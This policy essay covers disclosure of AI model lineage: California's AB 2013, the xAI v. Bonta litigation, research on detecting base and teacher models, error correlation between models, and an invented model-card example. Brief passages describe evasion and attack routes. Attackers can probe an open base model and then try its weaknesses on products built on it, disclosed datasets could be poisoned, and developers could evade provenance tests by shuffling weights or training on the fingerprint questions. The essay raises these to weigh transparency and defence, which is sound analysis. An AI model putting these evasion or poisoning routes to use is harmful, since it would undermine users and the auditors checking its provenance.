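The main court case on this objection concerns the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (AB 2013, 2024). The law applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, free or paid. Since January 1, 2026, these developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, even for systems released as far back as 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

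The law requires very little about lineage. One of the twelve topics is whether the developer used synthetic data generation, but a developer can answer yes without naming the model that generated the data. The Legislature also defined the term narrowly, as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. The definition fits a program that turns real patient records into invented ones. It fits less well when a developer sends a chatbot 100,000 questions and trains on the answers, so the developer might argue that it doesn't have to report this kind of distillation.

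Someone who fine-tunes another company's model has to describe her fine-tuning data, but the law doesn't expressly require her to name the base model. Cursor could probably have complied for Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5.

### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI and owns Cursor, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day, it posted a limited disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January, it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against the company during the case.

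xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes a detailed case for secrecy. A model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their rivals don't use. For example, many companies that train a model on law will use the courts' own websites. One of them might also collect legal briefs on common questions, and its model might do better as a result. If it had to name that source, its rivals could collect briefs too. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. It adds that even a combination of public sources can be a trade secret, because rivals don't know which combination works.

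xAI therefore argues that the law takes its property. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court recognized in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, and AB 2013 offers no compensation. xAI also says it started investing in its data in early 2023, before the bill existed, and had every reason to expect the law to protect it.

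xAI also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow. California had not defined "dataset", for instance, and xAI said it couldn't know whether a high-level summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. xAI had described what AI companies do in general, without alleging that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge pointed to xAI's statement that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". Courts can let companies file sensitive information under seal, so xAI might have been able to give more detail without revealing it to rivals.

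The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts use three main tests for laws that force companies to disclose information:

- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wanted, requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires a substantial interest and a law that goes no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It generally allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the burden is reasonable.

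Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which helps people choose between products. He didn't believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he said the evidence was too thin to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed. He said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

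xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California argued in its July brief that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In its September reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Developers still have to comply in the meantime, and the case before Bernal is on hold.

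The appeal is only about the injunction, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger AI disclosure rules in California, Illinois and New York. A US law requiring lineage entries would face the same risk. A voluntary norm or a private hospital's purchase contract would not, because these constitutional limits apply to governments.

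### How far the secrecy argument reaches

California's best reply to xAI is that AB2013 asks only for general information, but the state couldn't use that reply to defend a law requiring developers to name a model's teacher. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries. If the state accepts these, xAI will find it hard to argue that complying means giving up secrets. But OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists only broad sources, such as public material and synthetic data, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out whether two models learned from the same teacher.

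A base model's name has some commercial value. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing several models, and a rival that learned the result could skip the comparison. The rival would still lack the rest of what went into Composer 2, including Cursor's own data and the training that made up about three-quarters of the compute. Cursor named the same base again when it launched Composer 2.5, so it evidently considered the loss acceptable.

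The argument is stronger for teacher models. Suppose a developer discovers that a little-known model writes unusually good chemistry problems. Naming it would let competitors use it immediately. But a card could name the model and still leave out the rest of the method, including the prompts, the filters and the proportion of each kind of problem. OpenAI left out such details when it named three sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, although naming its own models revealed less than naming an unusual outside source would have.

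Lawmakers could weaken the property claim by applying a lineage rule only to future models. Sokhansanj explains that whether a disclosure law takes a company's property depends partly on how much secrecy the company could expect when it developed the information. Retroactive rules like AB 2013's are more open to challenge. Lawmakers could also let developers redact genuine secrets, as California does in SB 53, its safety law for the most advanced models. If developers had to mark each redaction, readers would at least know that something was missing.

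Trade secrets are the biggest obstacle to disclosing training data. The small, specialized datasets that most help users anticipate a model's faults may also be the ones competitors most want to know about. Publishing a fingerprint of the whole corpus would be worse for the developer, because competitors could check possible sources against it one by one. The EU's template seldom requires developers to name private datasets, which protects much of the commercially valuable information but leaves users with little information about specialized data.

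A percentage of overlap with a well-known public corpus reveals less. If a developer reports that it used 70% of FineWeb-Edu, a competitor learns nothing about the developer's licensed or private data. The competitor does learn how much of FineWeb-Edu the developer considered worth using, which is also valuable by xAI's argument.

Error correlation is different because it describes outputs. In its motion, xAI contends that consumers care about how a model performs and find test results far more useful than lists of datasets. It cites its own model cards, which report results from tests such as those for political bias. By that reasoning, a developer has less reason to object to testing whether its model repeats another's mistakes. But output tests can't fully replace the other two items, since they won't reveal a license condition and can easily miss a backdoor that nobody thought to look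 for.

### When naming a teacher admits a breach

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A developer that has broken such a term would give the other company evidence for a lawsuit by filling in the lineage entry honestly, and could avoid this by leaving it blank. A disclosure requirement would therefore penalize honest developers more than dishonest ones. The entries most likely to be missing would be those that link competing companies' models, which users already tend to assume are unrelated.

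This problem became an international dispute in 2026. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

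Both governments could be right about distillation, which is common and not illegal in itself but can still break a supplier's terms. The accusation gives the Chinese companies a strong reason not to name American teacher models, whether or not they used any. A truthful entry could now embarrass the company and support a lawsuit and new restrictions from Washington.

If the accusation is true of Kimi K2.5, American models would also be ancestors of Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi. A company that had Claude or a GPT model check Composer's code might then be using one of Composer's ancestors as the checker. Cursor might not know this, so even a card it filled in honestly could leave it out. Moonshot would be best placed to tell Cursor, but would have the most to lose by doing so.

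A developer's wish to hide a breach is a poor reason to excuse it from disclosure, but a disclosure rule has to account for that wish. One way is to have the card distinguish "none" from "not disclosed". A developer can leave a blank without saying anything false, and a buyer might take the blank to mean that the model has no ancestors. A false "none" could expose the developer to fines where the law requires the entry, or to claims from customers who relied on it, so some developers would choose "not disclosed" instead. A careful buyer would treat that answer as a reason to test for shared errors.

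The objection also applies to only some kinds of lineage. A developer that trains on its own older models, or has permission to use an outside teacher, can disclose this without breaking anyone's terms. For base models with published weights, the license may require disclosure, as Kimi K2.5's does for large commercial products. A company that bans distillation could sell permission for it, on condition that the student's model card names the teacher.

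Contracts can limit the disclosure of training data too. A data vendor may forbid its customers to name it or describe what they bought. A developer can't easily change an old contract, but it can ask for permission to disclose when it signs the next one. A rule that applied only to new models would give developers time to negotiate that permission.

Error correlation can cause a similar but milder problem, because a very high figure, like the one for the Writer and Google models, might lead people to suspect distillation, although it wouldn't prove a breach. Leaving the figure off the card would offer little protection, since outside researchers found the match between those two models in public leaderboard data.

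### Attackers and defenders

Attackers can also use lineage information. If they know that a closed product runs on a model with published weights, they can study that model on their own computers, where the product's developer can't see them, and then try the weaknesses they find on the product. If they know that two products have the same base, they also have reason to try a weakness found in one on the other.

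Secrecy protects a company most when it has changed the base model only lightly and nobody outside knows which one it used. But outsiders may find out, as happened with Composer 2. An attacker can also try a known weakness on many products without knowing how they are related, and although most attempts will fail, only one needs to work.

Defenders need more complete information than attackers do. Suppose researchers announce a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, and a bank uses forty AI products from different suppliers. The bank has to find every product built on Kimi, and it may not have permission to check by attacking its suppliers' systems. If each model card named the base model, the bank could search the cards in minutes instead of writing to forty suppliers and waiting for replies while attackers are already trying the flaw.

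For most products, the defenders' need seems more important. Naming a base model doesn't reveal a flaw in it, and researchers can still keep a newly found flaw private until developers have had time to fix it. A lineage rule could reasonably exempt a few systems, as AB 2013 already does for systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and for defense systems available only to the federal government.

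Naming datasets carries a different risk, because it could show attackers which collections to tamper with to corrupt future models. They already know about the big public web collections, so the risk is greater for small datasets that accept contributions from anyone. But disclosure can help defenders too. In its 2026 page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP, a policy group that supports the California law, argues that removing dangerous material from training data may be the best safeguard against people using AI to make weapons. Outsiders can't check from a high-level summary whether a developer has done this, so the argument supports giving more detailed information to a trusted inspector.

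A published error correlation would be of limited use to attackers. They could learn from it that a message that fools one model has a good chance of fooling the model that checks it. But they would also need to know which two models a company combines, and a model card doesn't include that. The figure would come from ordinary test questions, which may be a poor guide to how the models respond to deliberate attacks.

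### Would anyone use the information?

Even harmless disclosure can waste effort. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring companies and professionals to inform people rarely achieve their aims. Their examples include loan documents and medical consent forms. For such a law to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, the discloser has to present it well, and the recipient has to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. People often don't read the disclosures. Long forms contain too much to absorb, and even short ones become a burden when there are dozens.

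Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argued that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap, so they may choose it over something more effective. The same could happen with model cards. If a hospital uses one model to check another, a regulator might accept a list of each model's ancestors when it should have asked for test results. If the two lists had no names in common, everyone involved might feel safer than the evidence justified.

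xAI similarly argues in its case against AB 2013 that ordinary consumers lack the expertise to judge a model by its datasets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the dataset summaries to ingredient labels, which most shoppers ignore but someone with a nut allergy reads every time. The group also says that some readers are professionals, such as people who buy AI products for companies in regulated industries.

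This reply is stronger for model cards than for consumer forms, because people who combine models usually have some technical knowledge and a specific decision to make. But experts skip things too, and most of the software builders Ajibode and colleagues surveyed did not rate disclosing the base model as critical. In a document as long as Anthropic's 200-page card, even experts have to find the relevant line before they can use it.

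This problem would affect some of the three items more than others. A base model's name takes one line, and a program can read it and warn someone who never opens the card. A percentage of training-data overlap or an error correlation is harder to use because the reader also has to know how the developer calculated it.

### The burden on small developers

Disclosure costs more for older models and is harder for small developers to afford. xAI told the court that it would have to find and summarize records for every model it had released since 2022, and that this gets harder the older the model is. A large company can afford the work, but AB 2013 has no exemption for small ones. The law also covers people who substantially change an existing model, including by fine-tuning it. A student who fine-tunes a model and offers it free to the public could have the same duty to publish as OpenAI.

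Naming the base model would take her a minute, because she chose it herself. She probably also knows which chatbot wrote her training examples, unless she downloaded them from someone with poor records. In that case, she should be able to write "unknown" after a reasonable effort to find out. If she says nothing, someone else may have to search for the information later, as Wang and colleagues did for the medical models that depended on PLIP.

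Describing her own training data would also be fairly easy, since a fine-tuning set is small. Requiring her to measure its overlap with other models' data would be unreasonable, because she would need access to corpora that large companies keep secret. Even comparing it with public corpora could take more storage and computing power than she has.

Error correlation is cheaper to measure, but the cost adds up. Suppose a small developer has to compare her model with 50 others on 12,000 questions, and each answer takes 500 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, running the other models would cost $60 each, or $3,000 for all 50. If a thousand small developers did the same, they would spend $3 million running the same 50 models on the same questions, and they would have to repeat part of the work whenever one of those models changed. If someone published the 50 models' answers once, each developer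 would only have to run her own model, for about $60.

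## Who should measure and check, and what a card entry could look like

Developers should report their models' lineage because they know it better than anyone else. Outsiders should measure error correlation, since anyone with access to two models can do so and a developer could pick the comparisons that make its model look good. Outsiders can also check some lineage claims. Their tests are good at finding an undisclosed base model when both models' weights are public, less reliable when they aren't, and weakest at finding an undisclosed teacher.

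### What a developer could choose

A developer can report a much lower error correlation without falsifying anything. In Chen's results, the average correlation on science questions was less than half that on mathematics, so testing on science instead of mathematics could halve the figure. The developer could also compare its model with weak ones, since less accurate models tend to share fewer errors, or compare it with fifty models and publish only the five lowest correlations.

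Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively to make their models look good. They suggest outside audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and community tests. For lineage, the usefulness of these checks depends on what outsiders can detect.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a test for whether two models started from the same weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer adds together, so their order doesn't affect the model's answers. If two developers start from separate random weights, there is no reason to expect the first unit in one model to resemble the first unit in the other.

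The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs tend to be in the same positions. In a fine-tune they usually are, because training changes the units without moving them. In unrelated models, every order is equally likely, so the test can give an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. With only ten units, for example, all ten would line up by chance about once in 3.6 million tries.

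The researchers compared 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs, and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2, and found no such link for Writer's Palmyra-Fin-70B. It did not wrongly link two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random weights.

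A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units before releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which pairs the units twice, using a different part of each unit's calculation each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't defeat this version. The second version also works on models with different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its p-values are not guaranteed to be exact, though they behaved as they should on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

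Both versions of the test require the weights of both models. Outsiders can't use them on the Google and Writer models that gave nearly identical wrong answers, because Google has not published its model's weights. Like other comparisons of weights, the tests also can't show whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Llemma is also a fairly mild case of further training compared with Composer 2.5, into which Cursor put nearly six times Kimi K2.5's compute.

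### Comparing answers

If the weights are secret, an outsider has to compare the models' outputs. Simple similarity is misleading as evidence of lineage. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than the first LLaMA's did, even though CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2 and Meta trained the first LLaMA separately.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) deal with this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* by using unrelated models as a baseline. They give thousands of short random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parents and the unrelated models, and count how often each model's next token matches the suspect's. Suppose one possible parent matches on 60% of prompts, and the closest of the other models on 45%. If chance is unlikely to explain the gap, they conclude that the suspect descends from that parent.

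The test was tried on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. With more prompts, it found more real links but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect small similarities that had other causes.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on which unrelated models form the baseline. With only four, picked at random, the share of reported links that were real fell to 55% for general-purpose models and below 10% for a more varied collection. Two medical models may match just because both write like doctors, so the baseline for a medical model should include other medical models. The test can also miss a parent if the developer has retrained the model enough to change most of its answers.

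*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses shared mistakes as evidence of lineage. It selects multiple-choice questions on which the possible parent confidently chooses the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered, but an unrelated model rarely does. Forty such questions make up the parent's fingerprint. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the two models gave the parent's answer 32 and 21 times.

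In *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models and detected 87.8% of the related ones, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. When the parent was a pretrained model, older methods, including the one from Nikolić and colleagues, performed at or barely above chance. In those tests, the parent received plain text, while many of the suspect models received prompts in a chat format. When all the models received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' method ranked pairs slightly better overall, but Zhang and colleagues' method still detected more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

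A 1% false alarm rate is still a problem for anyone who screens many models. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 pairs, of which 10 are related. She would find about nine of the ten but also flag about ten of the 990 unrelated pairs, so more than half of the pairs she flagged would be unrelated. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on this score alone. They also assume that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade the test. Their questions come from a public collection, so a developer could train its model to answer them differently.

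### Using the parent's training records

The parent's developer can run a test that doesn't need a baseline of other models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which relies on models remembering text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The developer takes a sample of its own training documents and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It then checks whether those probabilities tend to be higher for documents that its own model saw later. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order, even if it learned from the same documents.

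In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their developers had escaped detection only by damaging the models. One OLMo model still showed the trace after another 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, though the researchers had to run 256 million tokens through it to find the trace, which would cost about $2,600 at $10 per million tokens.

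The test also revealed a mistake in published documentation. A widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, not the deduplicated version listed.

Few developers would give an outside auditor their full training data in its original order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. A company like Moonshot could also run the test privately if it suspected a rival had built on its model.

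### Finding a teacher

A student model's teacher is harder to detect than its base model. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Counting the word sequences shared by student and teacher was unreliable, but the student tended to copy the teacher's grammatical patterns.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by also using an earlier version of the student. They collect text from each candidate teacher and measure how surprising it is to both versions, using the average negative logarithm of the probability that each version gives to the tokens. The score for a candidate is

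surprise to the earlier version − surprise to the student

and the candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. Suppose candidate A's text scores 2.0 with the earlier version and 1.5 with the student, while candidate B's scores 1.2 and 1.1. The student finds B's text less surprising, but B may simply write predictable text. A is the better suspect because its text became much less surprising between the two versions (by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for B).

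The researchers trained 19 students themselves and identified the right teacher out of four candidates every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. They also correctly picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models, but when they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they got none of the seven right. Companies hide the full reasoning of many closed models, so the method may fail for the teachers that developers have most reason to conceal. The method also did worse when the teacher had generated its text under unusual instructions.

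It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the model's teacher. The researchers removed the true teacher from the list in half of the trials, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their test was right 82.9% of the time when they set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, but only 60.5% of the time when they set it without any of that teacher's students. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model had no teacher.

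Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training. They found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from DeepSeek R1, and that R1 learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ model. They call these results preliminary. The method assumes one teacher in the last stage of training, but a commercial model may have several, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The researchers consider their result for OpenAI's gpt-oss models highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version and used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, instead.

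An unnamed teacher is easier to find if the card names the base model, because outsiders can then use the base model as the earlier version. They could use Kimi K2.5 this way for Composer 2.5, but they would also need Composer's token probabilities.

Together, these tests make it risky for a developer to deny using a base model, especially if it publishes its weights. They can't replace a developer's own list of ancestors, because none of them can reliably identify a model's teachers when there are several, and a model that only graded attempts during training leaves no text to compare.

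### Publishing answers instead of a figure

To let others measure error correlation, a developer could publish its model's answer to every question on a public test. Goel and colleagues want this to become normal practice. A buyer could then choose which models to compare it with and which statistic to use. The buyer could also calculate how often three models fail on the same question, which can't be worked out from pairwise figures.

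The files would be small. The answers to 12,000 multiple-choice questions take up 12 kilobytes at one letter each. The model's probabilities for ten options per question would add about 240 kilobytes at two bytes each.

Outsiders could also check the answers. If a developer had changed 5% of them to make its model look more independent, a customer who repeated 200 randomly chosen questions would have about one chance in 28,000 of missing every altered answer. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so the customer would have to look for more differences than repeated runs normally produce.

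Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. A model that has memorized the answers makes few mistakes on the test, so the errors it shares with other models there are little evidence of how it will fail elsewhere.

### An independent evaluator

An independent evaluator could avoid this by keeping the questions private. It would test every model on the same questions, with the same prompts and grading, and publish only the question numbers and each model's answers. Developers could not choose the test or the reference models.

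To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send its questions to the company that runs the model. The evaluator would need the company to promise not to train on them, and would still have to replace some questions regularly. Because correlations differ between tasks, important fields would also need their own tests. If developers paid the evaluator, it would have a reason to keep them happy, so large buyers such as hospitals and banks might be better funders.

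An evaluator is the best source of error correlations for a card. In fields that have no evaluator yet, published answers are the next best source. A correlation the developer calculates is useful only if the developer also publishes the answers behind it.

### Who sees the names of ancestors

A developer could publish the names of base models and of teacher models it had permission to use, and share more sensitive names only with customers under contract or with a regulator. The EU's documentation form already divides information by audience in this way.

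Someone choosing one model to check another often needs to know only whether the two share an ancestor, not which model it is. A regulator or auditor with both developers' confidential lists of ancestors could answer yes or no. It would have to limit these questions to real buyers, because a rival that asked about one well-known model after another might work out a hidden ancestor's name.

Confidential filing has two drawbacks. Outside researchers couldn't test the claims, so the regulator would have to check them itself. And a developer that had distilled a rival's model without permission might still leave that model out of its filing, though lying to a regulator can carry penalties that leaving a line off a public card does not.

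### What the heritage template covers

Chae and colleagues have written the most detailed form for lineage so far. Its heritage section has three main parts:

- **Base models.** The developer gives their names and exact versions, whether it continued pretraining and on how many tokens, whether and how it merged models, and any changes to the architecture.
- **Upstream influence.** The developer names other models that shaped this one, and their providers. It ticks the routes, which include synthetic data, distillation, imitation of another model's preferences, and AI feedback. It also ticks what they influenced, such as reasoning, style, refusals or safety norms, and estimates their share of all training data and of alignment data if it can.
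- **Synthetic data.** The developer states whether it used any, which models produced it, and whether it filtered the data or removed duplicates. It also describes what it doesn't know about the data's effects.

A later section asks for the name of any model that gave feedback during training, the stage at which it did so, and how much of that feedback people checked.

This form covers most of what a lineage entry needs, but a few changes would make it more useful. One set of tick boxes covers all the upstream models, so if a developer lists two models and ticks "synthetic data" and "AI feedback", readers can't tell which model supplied which. A row for each ancestor would fix this. The form has a field for the exact version of a base model but not of a teacher. It has a single box for distillation from outputs or probabilities, although hidden traits pass much more easily through probabilities.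 Developers also can't mark an ancestor as withheld.

The boxes for what an ancestor model influenced are less reliable than the rest of the form. A developer knows which model wrote its training examples, but it may not know whether those examples also changed how its own model refuses requests. Experiments on subliminal learning show that such effects can be invisible in the data. Unless the developer has tested for them, its answers are best read as what it intended.

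The template's biggest omission is behavioral overlap. It covers safety tests in detail and includes a box for comparing safety properties with the base model's, but it has no field for error correlation with any other model.

### A worked entry

Suppose a company called Northlake releases Heron 2.0, a model that checks summaries of clinical notes. All the names and figures in this example are invented. The lineage part of its card could look like this:

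| Ancestor | Route | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 3.0 | Starting weights | All weights before Northlake's own training | 95% of total compute |
| Birch 5.1 | Text, without probabilities | 40,000 examples of checked summaries | 80% of fine-tuning examples |
| Cedar 2.0 | Scores during reinforcement learning | Graded 300,000 attempts | All scores |
| Unknown | Possibly text | 10,000 examples that a vendor sold as doctors' work | 20% of fine-tuning examples |

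Under the table, Northlake would note that it has withheld no ancestors, that Birch's and Alder's cards list different base models, and that it asked the vendor on October 5, 2026, whether the doctors had used AI, but the vendor had no records. Northlake would link to Alder's card for more distant ancestors and name its datasets in the training data section of its own card.

The second part of the entry would come from an independent evaluator. On November 20, 2026, the evaluator gave Heron and five other models 2,000 four-option questions about clinical notes, and Heron got 200 wrong. The evaluator's rule is to include every named ancestor it can test, plus the most widely used models with no known link to Heron, which here are Fir 6.0 and Gorse 4.2.

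| Reference model | Questions wrong | Wrong together with Heron | Error correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 3.0 (base model) | 240 | 140 | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.65) |
| Cedar 2.0 (grader) | 180 | 95 | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.51) |
| Birch 5.1 (teacher) | 160 | 84 | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| Fir 6.0 | 140 | 72 | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) |
| Gorse 4.2 | 300 | 88 | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) |

The intervals show how much the figures could vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. Those for Cedar, Birch and Fir overlap too much for a buyer to rank the three by correlation. Alder clearly shares more errors with Heron than the others do. If a checker misses the mistakes it would make itself, Alder would miss 140 of Heron's 200 mistakes.

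Fir is a better choice than Gorse to check Heron's work, even though Fir's errors are more correlated with Heron's. Fir would miss 72 of Heron's mistakes and Gorse would miss 88, because Gorse makes more than twice as many mistakes overall and so has more chances to be wrong at the same time as Heron. The card should give these counts as well as the correlations, since a buyer who looked only at the last column would choose Gorse. It should also link to every model's answers and to the prompts and settings, so that a buyer can add a sixth model.

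### How the entry would age

The lineage part would rarely need updating, because Heron 2.0 will always have started from Alder 3.0. It could still need corrections if the vendor finds its records or Alder's developer names a teacher it had withheld. If Northlake's card links to Alder's instead of copying from it, readers will see changes to Alder's card without Northlake having to update its own.

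Someone who fine-tunes Heron could copy its lineage table and add a row, but she couldn't reuse its error correlations, because her training may have changed which questions the model gets wrong. In their template, Chae and colleagues similarly tell developers of derived models to extend the heritage section but repeat the safety tests.

The error correlations would go out of date much faster. Suppose each of the five reference models gets a new version every six months, at unrelated times. On average, one row would describe an outdated model after about a month, and all five would after six months. The old figures would still be correct for the versions named, but fewer and fewer buyers would be using those versions.

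Northlake shouldn't have to revise its card every time another company releases a model. The evaluator could add the new model's answers to its public file and recalculate the table, while the card keeps the original figures with their date and a link to the latest ones. If the evaluator replaces its questions, Heron 2.0's old answers are no longer comparable and the model has to be tested again. That may be impossible if Northlake has withdrawn it by then. If Northlake has published the weights, anyone can still run Heron 2.0 on the new questions.
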